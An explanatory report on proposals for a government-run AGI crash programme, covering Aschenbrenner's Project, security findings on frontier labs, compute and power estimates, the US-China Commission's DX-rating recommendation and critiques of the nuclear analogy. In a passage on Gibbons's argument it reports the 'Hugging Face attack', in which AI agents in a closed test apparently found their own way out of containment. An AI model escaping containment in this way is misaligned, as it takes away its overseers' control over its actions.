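*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one way the government could pressure companies to cooperate, using the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the executive make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the president directed the supply of advanced chips to a government project, nobody outside it could train a frontier model. Private owners would keep their companies, but the result would be close to nationalisation.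 Nobody has tested the act in this way, and the courts might object. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

For the merged effort, Aschenbrenner suggested a relationship like the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government. These differ because Boeing and Lockheed usually compete for contracts, while a joint venture would end the competition. The two companies did combine their rocket-launch businesses in 2006, with the Pentagon's support, and the new firm had a near-monopoly on large military launches until SpaceX won the right to bid in 2015. Contractors also gain a financial interest in the threat they are hired to counter. Adam Tooze, in a column that Al Bayan published in Arabic in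 October 2026, cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. He says much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington on alert so that the money would continue.

The government would keep control of military uses of superintelligence. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner did not discuss what would happen in the meantime to the companies' existing customers, who by 2026 were paying tens of billions of dollars a year. If the project took the chips that served them, Congress would have to replace that income as well as pay for new data centres.

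Although he called his main claim descriptive, some of the details are advice. In the footnote on Senate confirmation he says what he would "suggest", and on foreign policy he writes that "we should offer" other countries a share of the benefits. He wanted an early start so that officials would have a couple of years to improve security and get a merged laboratory working. That argument works only on readers who already think the project is inevitable, since anyone who doubts that can oppose the project instead.

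### Allies and other states

Aschenbrenner modelled the role of close allies on the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Under his plan, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other democracies would contribute their industry. He thought allies would also provide a check on how the United States used superintelligence.

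The original agreement turned out badly for Britain, the junior partner. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A British government that remembered this would want the Senate to approve the terms of a new agreement before it handed over DeepMind's researchers.

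Aschenbrenner proposed a second deal for countries outside the coalition, including non-democracies. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with military uses. He based the deal on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear aid, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

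The nuclear bargain took a generation to reach. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (September 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, because it saw the plan as an attempt to consolidate an American advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. By then five countries had tested a bomb, and the treaty let all five keep theirs. Aschenbrenner expected the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030, which would leave very little time to negotiate. China would be in the position the Soviet Union was in in 1946, and the same article notes that China has recently interpreted American calls for an AI slowdown in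 the same way.

### Why the weights matter most

Aschenbrenner wrote that "in some sense, security alone is sufficient" to make a government project necessary. He argued that a rival who copied a model's weights would catch up at once, however much time and money the model had taken to develop, and that no private company could keep out China's intelligence services if stealing the weights became their top priority. In his view, only the government could provide the vetting, intelligence support and physical protection that the data centres would need. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and with less freedom to leave their jobs.

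The last step is weak because the need for government help with security doesn't by itself require the companies to merge. The Pentagon already imposes security rules on private contractors that compete with each other. But those rules have failed at times. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of design data on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed builds. Security also failed at the Manhattan Project, even though the Army ran it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

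Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on the national security risks of AI, spent a year studying how to protect a national AGI project. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, researchers at the leading AI companies and data centre builders. They concluded that the Chinese state had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories, and that until someone secured them there was "no lead for us to lose". They thought China might watch an American company approach superintelligence, steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the company's remaining work and have Chinese firms finish building it.

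Their most concrete findings concern sabotage. In November 2024 they visited a large AI data centre, which cost about $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The authors withheld the method, but they say simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

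Supply chains were a deeper problem. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could be used for sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor server hardware, which keep running even when the main server is off and can read its lowest-level software. Taiwan also did nearly all of the advanced packaging for AI chips, which joins processors to their memory. The Harrises calculated that if a factory in Arizona made nothing else, it could produce the processors for about 11.5 million H100s (an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022) a year, but those processors would still need packaging.

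The report also estimates how long the security work would take. RAND had published a scale of protection for model weights, in which level five is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. One expert told the Harrises that even level four would take a year and a half to two years, and that level five would almost certainly require new buildings. Chip designs take longer to change. These lead times support Aschenbrenner's preference for an early start, but they are a problem for his forecast. If Washington acts only after a shock in 2027, the secure site would be ready around 2029, when he expected the intelligence explosion to be already under way.

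Much of this evidence is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous and whole passages are blacked out. Most of the interviewees also worked in attack or defence. The known cases of espionage that the Harrises cite, such as a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that China tries to steal AI technology and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has copied the weights of a leading model. The evidence of supply-chain problems, however, doesn't depend on secret testimony.

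The Harrises treat the large number of Chinese nationals at American laboratories as an insider threat, but a project that excluded them would lose many of its best researchers. The Manhattan Project depended on people who would have failed a strict security test. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for part of his time on the project, and in 1943 Groves cleared Oppenheimer over the objections of his own security officers. Fuchs, a German refugee who spied for the Soviet Union, is an argument for stricter vetting.

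The report's plans for oversight are less developed. The Harrises wanted something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. They also wanted an "offramp" by which its economic benefits would eventually reach ordinary Americans. They warned that superintelligence might be impossible to control, and wanted the project to weigh that possibility when deciding which capabilities to build. At the same time, they wanted it to move fast and disrupt rival projects abroad, and they acknowledged that these aims conflict.

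### How large a training run the state could pay for

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, Arden Berg and Anson Ho estimated what a national effort could build by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government starts the project, that it pools the private sector's chips, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as in earlier crash programmes. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year at today's GDP. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA took 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

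They used the larger sum and supposed that the government spent it every year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. An H100 delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, in a number format that doubles the speed. The size of the training run is then:

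0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

As a check, extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers gave the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The final estimate was roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation that trained GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had found that planned data centre campuses could support runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A national project would therefore reach the upper part of that range two or three years early.

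Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. They thought this was feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could order suppliers to put the project first. They assumed that newer chips use far less energy for the same work and that utilisation would be 40%. If this means that the chips draw only 40% of their rated power, the estimate is probably too low, because a chip running a training job well below its peak speed still draws most of its rated power.

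Berg and Ho acknowledged other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan could lead to a national project while cutting off its supply of chips. Companies also scale up through a series of smaller trial runs, which more money can't always speed up. Berg and Ho did not model how so much extra demand would affect chip prices.

Their second method uses no public money. It pools the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway under one organisation. Berg and Ho found that this alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five and bring the trend forward by about a year.

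Company spending has since passed the sums in Berg and Ho's first method. Four technology companies planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, three times the Apollo-scale budget and six times the Manhattan-scale one. This comparison overstates what the companies could put into a single project, because some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the rest serves existing customers. The companies also compete with each other and build at many sites. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 had about an eighth of the power that their project would need. A government that wanted a much larger training run in 2026 would have gained more by pooling the companies' chips than by appropriating new money.

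### When a crash programme can work

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell whether AGI was close enough for a Manhattan Project to be worthwhile. They argued that money speeds up research only when the problem has enough "surface area", meaning many people can work on separate parts of it at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems to work on. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into tasks such as enrichment and metallurgy. Levin and Maas called this later stage the "runway".

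Governments can start an AGI project too early. From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative in pursuit of something like AGI, long before anyone understood what that would take.

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field had reached the runway, and thought AI probably had not reached it in 2020. Several of the signs are now much stronger. They looked for a known relation between resources and results, and Aschenbrenner's counting of orders of magnitude is a rough version of this. They asked whether progress depended more on capital than on rare insights, and whether researchers could pursue several approaches in parallel. Both are truer now than in 2020. They also suggested watching for companies that suddenly wanted vastly more money, because this would mean the companies had found a way to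 use it. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year.

Feedback is slower than the test calls for, because the largest training runs take months. The remaining sign is the hardest to find, since Levin and Maas wanted a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI and a goal as clear as exploding a bomb. Aschenbrenner and the Commission did not agree on what AGI was, so a government could spend the money, announce success and still face a dispute about whether it had built AGI.

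The test also assumed that only a state could afford such a rapid effort. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, effectively beyond private means. Ten times what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 would be about a quarter of American GDP. Companies have already paid for the kind of acceleration that was supposed to need a government, so money was not the constraint in 2026.

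A Hindustan Times column argues that if American companies can't sell what their research produces, or if free Chinese models undercut their prices, investors will stop funding them and the national security state "will likely engulf top-tier AI". The government would then be rescuing the companies, probably as progress slowed, whereas in Aschenbrenner's scenario it steps in as progress speeds up.

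Power, secure sites and a reliable chip supply were the scarcer resources in 2026. Energy specialists told the Harrises that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to build, but could take just over two without permit and supply problems. The government can speed up construction through exemptions and guaranteed purchases without running a laboratory, though a White House official warned the Harrises that exemptions from environmental review can be hard to defend in court.

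### Contracts and rules instead of a takeover

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok objected that Aschenbrenner's premises would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity, which every tank factory needs, and for steel, explosives and computing. No such projects happened. Governments bought the products and kept secret only the last few steps of turning them into weapons. A foreign power with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls so much of their production.

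Tabarrok based his objection on Aschenbrenner's own account of "unhobbling". He argued that if a raw model is of limited use until someone gives it tools, instructions and knowledge of a particular job, it is more like electricity than a bomb. Aschenbrenner had reported that GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems on its own and 14% to 23% when Devin, another company's software, organised its work. In Tabarrok's view, the armed forces could buy the same models as everyone else and guard their own applications.

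One reader who worked at an AI start-up replied on the forum LessWrong that this software had been cheap and easy to build. To keep China from having AGI, the United States has to guard the step that China would find hard to reproduce, and the surrounding software is a poor candidate. The reply is persuasive on this point, because the training run is the expensive step and stealing the weights, which hold its results, saves a rival the most money. Tabarrok's examples still count against the word "inevitable", since governments have seldom taken over an industry merely because the armed forces depended on it.

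Anton Leicht's *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* questioned the Project's timing. Aschenbrenner expected early AGI to be fairly easy to control and the jump to superintelligence to take less than a year. Leicht argued that a shock big enough to make the government act was therefore unlikely before AGI and would come too late after it. The shock would have to come early enough to merge the companies but late enough that nobody doubted the danger. That window could pass if a terrorist's attempt to use AI failed or other news crowded out a breakthrough. The Harrises' lead times narrow it further. The Hugging Face attack suggests that serious incidents can come earlier than Leicht expected, though this one did not lead to a government takeover.

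Leicht also pointed out that the companies could read the forecast. An executive who expected the state to seize AGI would have less reason to invest in building it, and might stop just short of the capability that would cause alarm. Investment since then shows no sign of this. He was more worried that companies would conceal their progress, by understating what their models could do or by saving up computing power and skipping a generation, and that the government would notice too late. OpenAI did publish a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. But a company that expected to lose its business by telling the truth would have more reason to hide things, so the threat of a takeover could weaken the disclosure that an early project would rely on.

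Officials would also start with less knowledge than their predecessors on the atomic bomb had. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (October 2026) notes that the government had begun that work itself and understood the science. A former researcher told the Harrises that officials do not really know what is going on inside the AI companies. A government could learn a good deal by inspecting the companies before deciding whether to own them.

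### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Officials have kept comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about leaving major decisions to one person. She also finds it misleading, because a president who can order a nuclear strike is elected and can be impeached, while the head of an AI company answers to investors.

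Gibbons's sharper objection concerned "surety", the Defense Department's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces guard warheads and design them so that nobody can set them off without authority, whereas an AI company makes money by giving as many people as possible access to its product. Gibbons used the Hugging Face attack to show that even a model in a closed test can be harder to contain than a warhead, since the agents found their own way out. She argued that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, they ought to have the same surety, but she doubted this was possible now that the models had spread so widely.

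This objection applies better to today's industry than to The Project, which would end public access to its most powerful systems. Aschenbrenner proposed to solve the surety problem by building superintelligence under guard from the start. But models only slightly less capable would already be on sale or free to download. A month before the Commission's report, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the "cat is out of the bag" for governments that want a monopoly on the technology. He also thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

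The deepest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily AI can be copied. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a working bomb design in 1945, but its scientists still needed plutonium, and the reactor and processing plant to make it were not ready until about 1949. Nuclear material is scarce and inspectors can measure and count it, which is why the Non-Proliferation Treaty can work at all. Model weights can be copied perfectly onto a few hard drives in hours, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice. The *Foreign Affairs* analysis makes the same contrast, and adds that nuclear technology has fairly few uses while AI is entering almost every industry. The AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025) gives AI's wide range of uses as the main reason to reject the nuclear model.

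A stolen model still needs chips to run on. A thief with a few thousand chips could use the model but could not run the hundreds of millions of automated researchers that Aschenbrenner imagined. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, since they are expensive and few factories can make them. They are harder to track, though, because companies buy the same chips by the million for ordinary business. The Harrises described how Chinese firms had obtained restricted chips through new subsidiaries that were not on American blacklists.

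## The US-China commission's Manhattan Project recommendation

The Commission's version was only about 130 words long, while Aschenbrenner described The Project over a whole essay. But the Commission was officially advising Congress, and all of its members had voted for the report.

### The Commission and its vote

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed a law clearing the way for permanent normal trade relations with China. Its twelve members serve two-year terms. The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and the Senate choose three each, so neither party's appointees can outvote the other's. Most members have worked in government, on congressional staffs, in universities or in business.

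According to the web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), the Commission reports to Congress and recommends "legislative and administrative action" where appropriate. Its recommendations are not binding. Congress does not vote on them or reply to them, and one becomes law only if members write it into a bill and pass it.

According to its *2024 Report to Congress*, all 12 members of the Commission voted to approve the report. They voted on the whole document, so the result does not show how strongly each of them supported a national AGI programme. They did agree that it was among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations, and they put it first. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues.

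### The terms of the recommendation

The Commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. "Racing" implies that a rival is also pursuing AGI, which the Commission would need to show. The Pentagon routinely uses "acquiring" to mean buying equipment, but the Commission did not say whether the government would own the finished system, license it, or accept an American company owning it. The next lines describe the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which a private company could achieve by itself.

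The definition of AGI has a similar problem. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as capable as a good professional in every field would meet only the first half. An official running the programme would need to know which half counted, since years of work and a great deal of money might separate them. The Washington Times (2024) and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the definition with "usurp" where the Commission's published text has "surpass", so "usurp" probably appeared in an early copy. The Commission has kept the definition, and its staff cited it again in March 2026 in a glossary in the working paper *Two Loops* (2026).

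The Commission then named two tools. The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and agencies generally can't promise money it has not yet provided. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases and pay a cancellation charge if Congress later stops the funding. The Navy buys submarines this way. A cloud company with a five-year government order could borrow against it to build a data centre that would otherwise look too risky.

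The Commission did not say how much the contracts should be worth, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the report contained no specific funding plan. That makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project hard to assess, because the wording would fit a programme of either $2 billion or $200 billion a year.

### How a DX rating works

The other tool was a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department runs under the Defense Production Act. DO-rated orders go ahead of unrated commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO, and reserves DX for a few programmes such as the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

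Suppose that a factory finishes one large power transformer a month. It has promised the March transformer to a city utility, the April one to a Navy shipyard and the May one to a hospital group. The shipyard's order has a DO rating and the others have none. An AI company now places two orders, for one transformer each, and wants both by the end of April. The schedule depends on the rating:

| Month | Existing schedule | AI orders unrated | AI orders rated DO | AI orders rated DX |
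|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Utility | Utility | AI company | AI company |
| April | Shipyard | Shipyard | Shipyard | AI company |
| May | Hospital | Hospital | AI company | Shipyard |
| June | Free | AI company | Utility | Utility |
| July | Free | AI company | Hospital | Hospital |

If the orders are unrated, the factory can refuse them or offer June and July. With a DO rating, it must accept the first order and fill it with the March transformer meant for the utility. It can't fill the second with the shipyard's April transformer, because one DO order may not displace another that the factory has already accepted. It must reject the second order for April and say it could deliver in May. With a DX rating, the factory must accept both orders. The shipyard then moves to May, and the utility and the hospital wait until June and July.

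The factory has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order. It can refuse if it does not supply that kind of product, or if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale. The Defense Production Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it has to delay. It must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the steel mill and the copper-wire maker have to delay their other customers too.

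Chips are harder to obtain this way, because the priority system binds only companies in the United States. Nvidia would have to put a DX order for processors ahead of its other sales, and so would the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC at its Arizona factory. TSMC's factories in Taiwan would not have to, and neither would the plants there that package most AI chips.

The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover chips, servers, transformers, gas turbines and cooling equipment. A DX rating helps a buyer only because few other orders have one. If data centres are already the largest customers for some of these products, rating their orders mostly ranks those orders against each other. When two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, so an AI order could delay a part for a missile submarine. The rating also doesn't add any capacity. The utility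 in the example might need its transformer for the substation that will supply the AI company's data centre.

The defence secretary can already give a defence programme a DX rating without a new law, so the Commission was asking Congress to order him to use an existing power.

### The evidence in the 2024 report

The recommendation appears at the front of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the full report. The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing that commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg chaired. One witness reviewed Chinese AI investment and the institutions behind it; the testimony is in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

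Much of the chapter's evidence concerns China's ambition and spending. In 2017 the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in China's chip industry since 2014 had passed $150 billion before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. Huawei was building its own chips and software to replace Nvidia's, and claimed that nearly half of China's large language models were trained on them. The government planned to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025.

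The same chapter shows the United States ahead in most areas of AI, including advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67% of the world cloud market, against about 8% for the three largest Chinese providers. The Commission thought China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with existing technology. It also listed "inefficiencies" in China's state-directed innovation system among China's handicaps, though it went on to propose that Washington choose a technological goal and pay companies to reach it.

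The better argument for urgency is the Commission's remark that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does. China could therefore fall well short of American chip output and still have enough for its armed forces. That is a reason to worry about Chinese military AI, but it does not show that China was trying to build AGI, which by Aschenbrenner's account would take enormous amounts of computing power.

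Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to superintelligence, made this criticism on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the programme. He concluded that the Commission had given no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians said the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

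Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the text. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched with a model called GPT-3.5), and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These errors have little bearing on whether AGI is close or whether China wants it, but they suggest that the Commission prepared its most ambitious proposal carelessly. The muddled definition is more serious because Congress would have had to write it into law.

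Lovely did not deny that China was racing, and the lack of public evidence is a limited argument. The commissioners receive classified briefings and can put what they learn into a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published. Whether China was racing is a separate question, and there is much better evidence on it than the commission's report.

### The commissioners' explanations

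Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the United States should take the race extremely seriously. He argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power. He saw energy supply as a bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centres, a more modest step than a Manhattan Project.

Reuters identified Helberg as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the Defense Department. In December 2024, Trump chose him for a senior economic post at the State Department. Palantir could expect to gain from more government spending on AI, but most of the 12 commissioners who approved the report had no such connection. Some of Helberg's colleagues did have business interests in the Commission's subjects. Leland Miller ran China Beige Book, which sells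 data on the Chinese economy. Kimberly Glas led an American textile makers' trade association that had campaigned against the duty exemption for small parcels, which the Commission's second recommendation would abolish.

Kuiken gave the fullest defence. At the hearing that launched the report, he said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times. He did not explain why the disadvantage would be permanent, and the Commission's chapter contains no argument for this comparable to Aschenbrenner's claims about automated research and weapons.

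In the Axios interview, Kuiken described the programme as contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were also contracts with industry. Contractors did much of the work, but the government owned the bomb factories and everything they made. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI company under contract would presumably expect to keep its model and sell access to other customers.

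Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront. His reply addressed who should own the system, but the owner's nationality offers little protection if nobody can control it, and Kuiken did not say what the programme would do about that. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, expected the Trump administration to accept some regulation as events unfolded, but he was more concerned that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead.

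The interview took place soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. DeepSeek's model supports his narrower point that Chinese companies could advance faster than many Americans expected. But he was arguing for insurance against a surprise, which suggests that the Commission was not relying on secret proof of a Chinese AGI project. No evidence could count against his argument, since he had told his colleagues not to expect warning signs. Such insurance also carries risks, and the Commission did not consider whether an American race might cause the Chinese one it feared.

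### Comparison with Aschenbrenner's plan

Both proposals took the Manhattan Project as a model, but they have little else in common.

| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Leading companies merge or form a joint venture with the government, which controls military uses | Companies stay separate and receive government contracts |
| Security | Secure site, vetted staff and state protection of model weights | No provision |
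| Alignment | Part of the lead pays for time to solve safety problems | No provision |
| Oversight | Lawful chain of command, with Senate confirmation of key officials | No provision beyond Congress's control of funding |
| Allies | A coalition that pools talent, chips and industry | No provision |
| Treaty offer | Shared benefits for countries that give up their own projects | No provision |

Other parts of the report fill some of these gaps, for example by proposing to keep China-based investors off the boards of American technology companies and to coordinate export controls with allies. Neither step would protect model weights from theft. A short recommendation can leave details for Congress to settle, but this one was specific enough to name the rating suppliers should put on their orders.

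Without those provisions, the Commission's proposal would have given the same companies more money and faster deliveries, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take control. If he is right about Chinese espionage, speeding up the companies without protecting them would also speed up China's AI development.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

All 12 members again approved the Commission's *2025 Report to Congress*, which contained 28 recommendations. Nine of the ten most important were published, and none of those called for a national AGI programme. The other is in a classified annex. The Commission described it only as a recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China, so it may call for such a programme.

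The Commission also made the argument for racing in quantum computing. It wanted a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with major funding for quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects data today. It warned that being first could have irreversible consequences, and said it "presumes" China is racing to build such machines and probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had described the same reasoning to Axios. The quantum proposal was more specific than the AGI one. It named uses in codebreaking, drug discovery and materials, and listed the laboratories and training that Congress should fund.

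On AI, the 2025 report concentrated on keeping advanced chips out of China. The Commission wanted the government to track exported chips and to let Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones through the cloud instead of buying them. American authorities could then monitor the customers and cut off their access.

By 2026 the Commission's staff were describing a different kind of competition. In *Two Loops*, they argued that free Chinese models need less computing power to deploy, and that China could therefore collect industrial data from its factories without depending on the best chips. Even successful controls on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage. A country can benefit from using AI widely without reaching AGI first, so a crash programme to build AGI would be a poor answer to this danger.

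The Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI programme to Axios, were now the Commission's chair and vice chair. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations described two on AI. The Commission wanted independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before organisations use them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need.

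That second proposal would have part of the effect of the DX rating proposed in 2024. Both would give American buyers priority for scarce chips, but an export rule would restrict sales to Chinese buyers without changing which American buyers are served first.

### What Congress did

When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to Congress and the administration, and lawmakers were mostly occupied with the budget. Congress has since acted on other items from the Commission's 2024 top ten. In July 2025 it repealed the duty exemption for small parcels, effective 2027, and in December 2025 it used the annual defence act to limit American investment in Chinese technology. Many others had lobbied for both measures, so they can't be credited to the Commission alone.

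In July 2024, before the Commission's report, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for AI at the Energy Department and its laboratories. This was the closest senators had come to proposing a funded national AI programme. The bill was meant to serve science and security and did not aim to reach AGI first. It expired when that Congress ended.

Congress legislated on AGI in the December 2025 defence act, but on a much smaller scale than the Commission had proposed. The act directed the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, to study how the technology might develop, including towards AGI, and how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern it. The committee is advisory and has no mandate to build anything.

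## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both wrote as if China were racing the United States to AGI. But China might have had the means to compete and no plan to get there first, and its government might adopt such a plan only in response to an American project. The case for racing therefore needs evidence about China's abilities and aims, and some reason to think that an American project would not lead China to race.

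### Chips, power and algorithms

Aschenbrenner's account of China's abilities was more careful than the Commission's. In *Situational Awareness* he granted that Chinese language models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and that one well-known model had borrowed nearly all of its architecture from Meta's Llama 2. He compared China to Google, which looked hopelessly behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but caught up a good deal within a year and a half of deciding to compete. He thought China could do the same if it decided to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

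The first part of Aschenbrenner's argument was about chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. Huawei used that process for its Ascend 910B, which he estimated had a third to half the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. On that estimate, a cluster that cost an American company $100 billion would cost China $200 billion to $300 billion, which a government could afford. He admitted that nobody outside China knew how many of these chips SMIC could make.

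He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. The largest cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. In 2024 China added about 430 gigawatts and the United States about 50. More than 350 of China's 430 were wind and solar, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, but the gap is still very large. China also planned eight national computing clusters, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), and its most efficient new data centres used only 4% more energy than their computers alone, compared with 10% more at Google.

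Aschenbrenner thought the American advantage was in algorithms, and that within a few years better ones could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He also thought security at the American companies was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished model.

### What DeepSeek showed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

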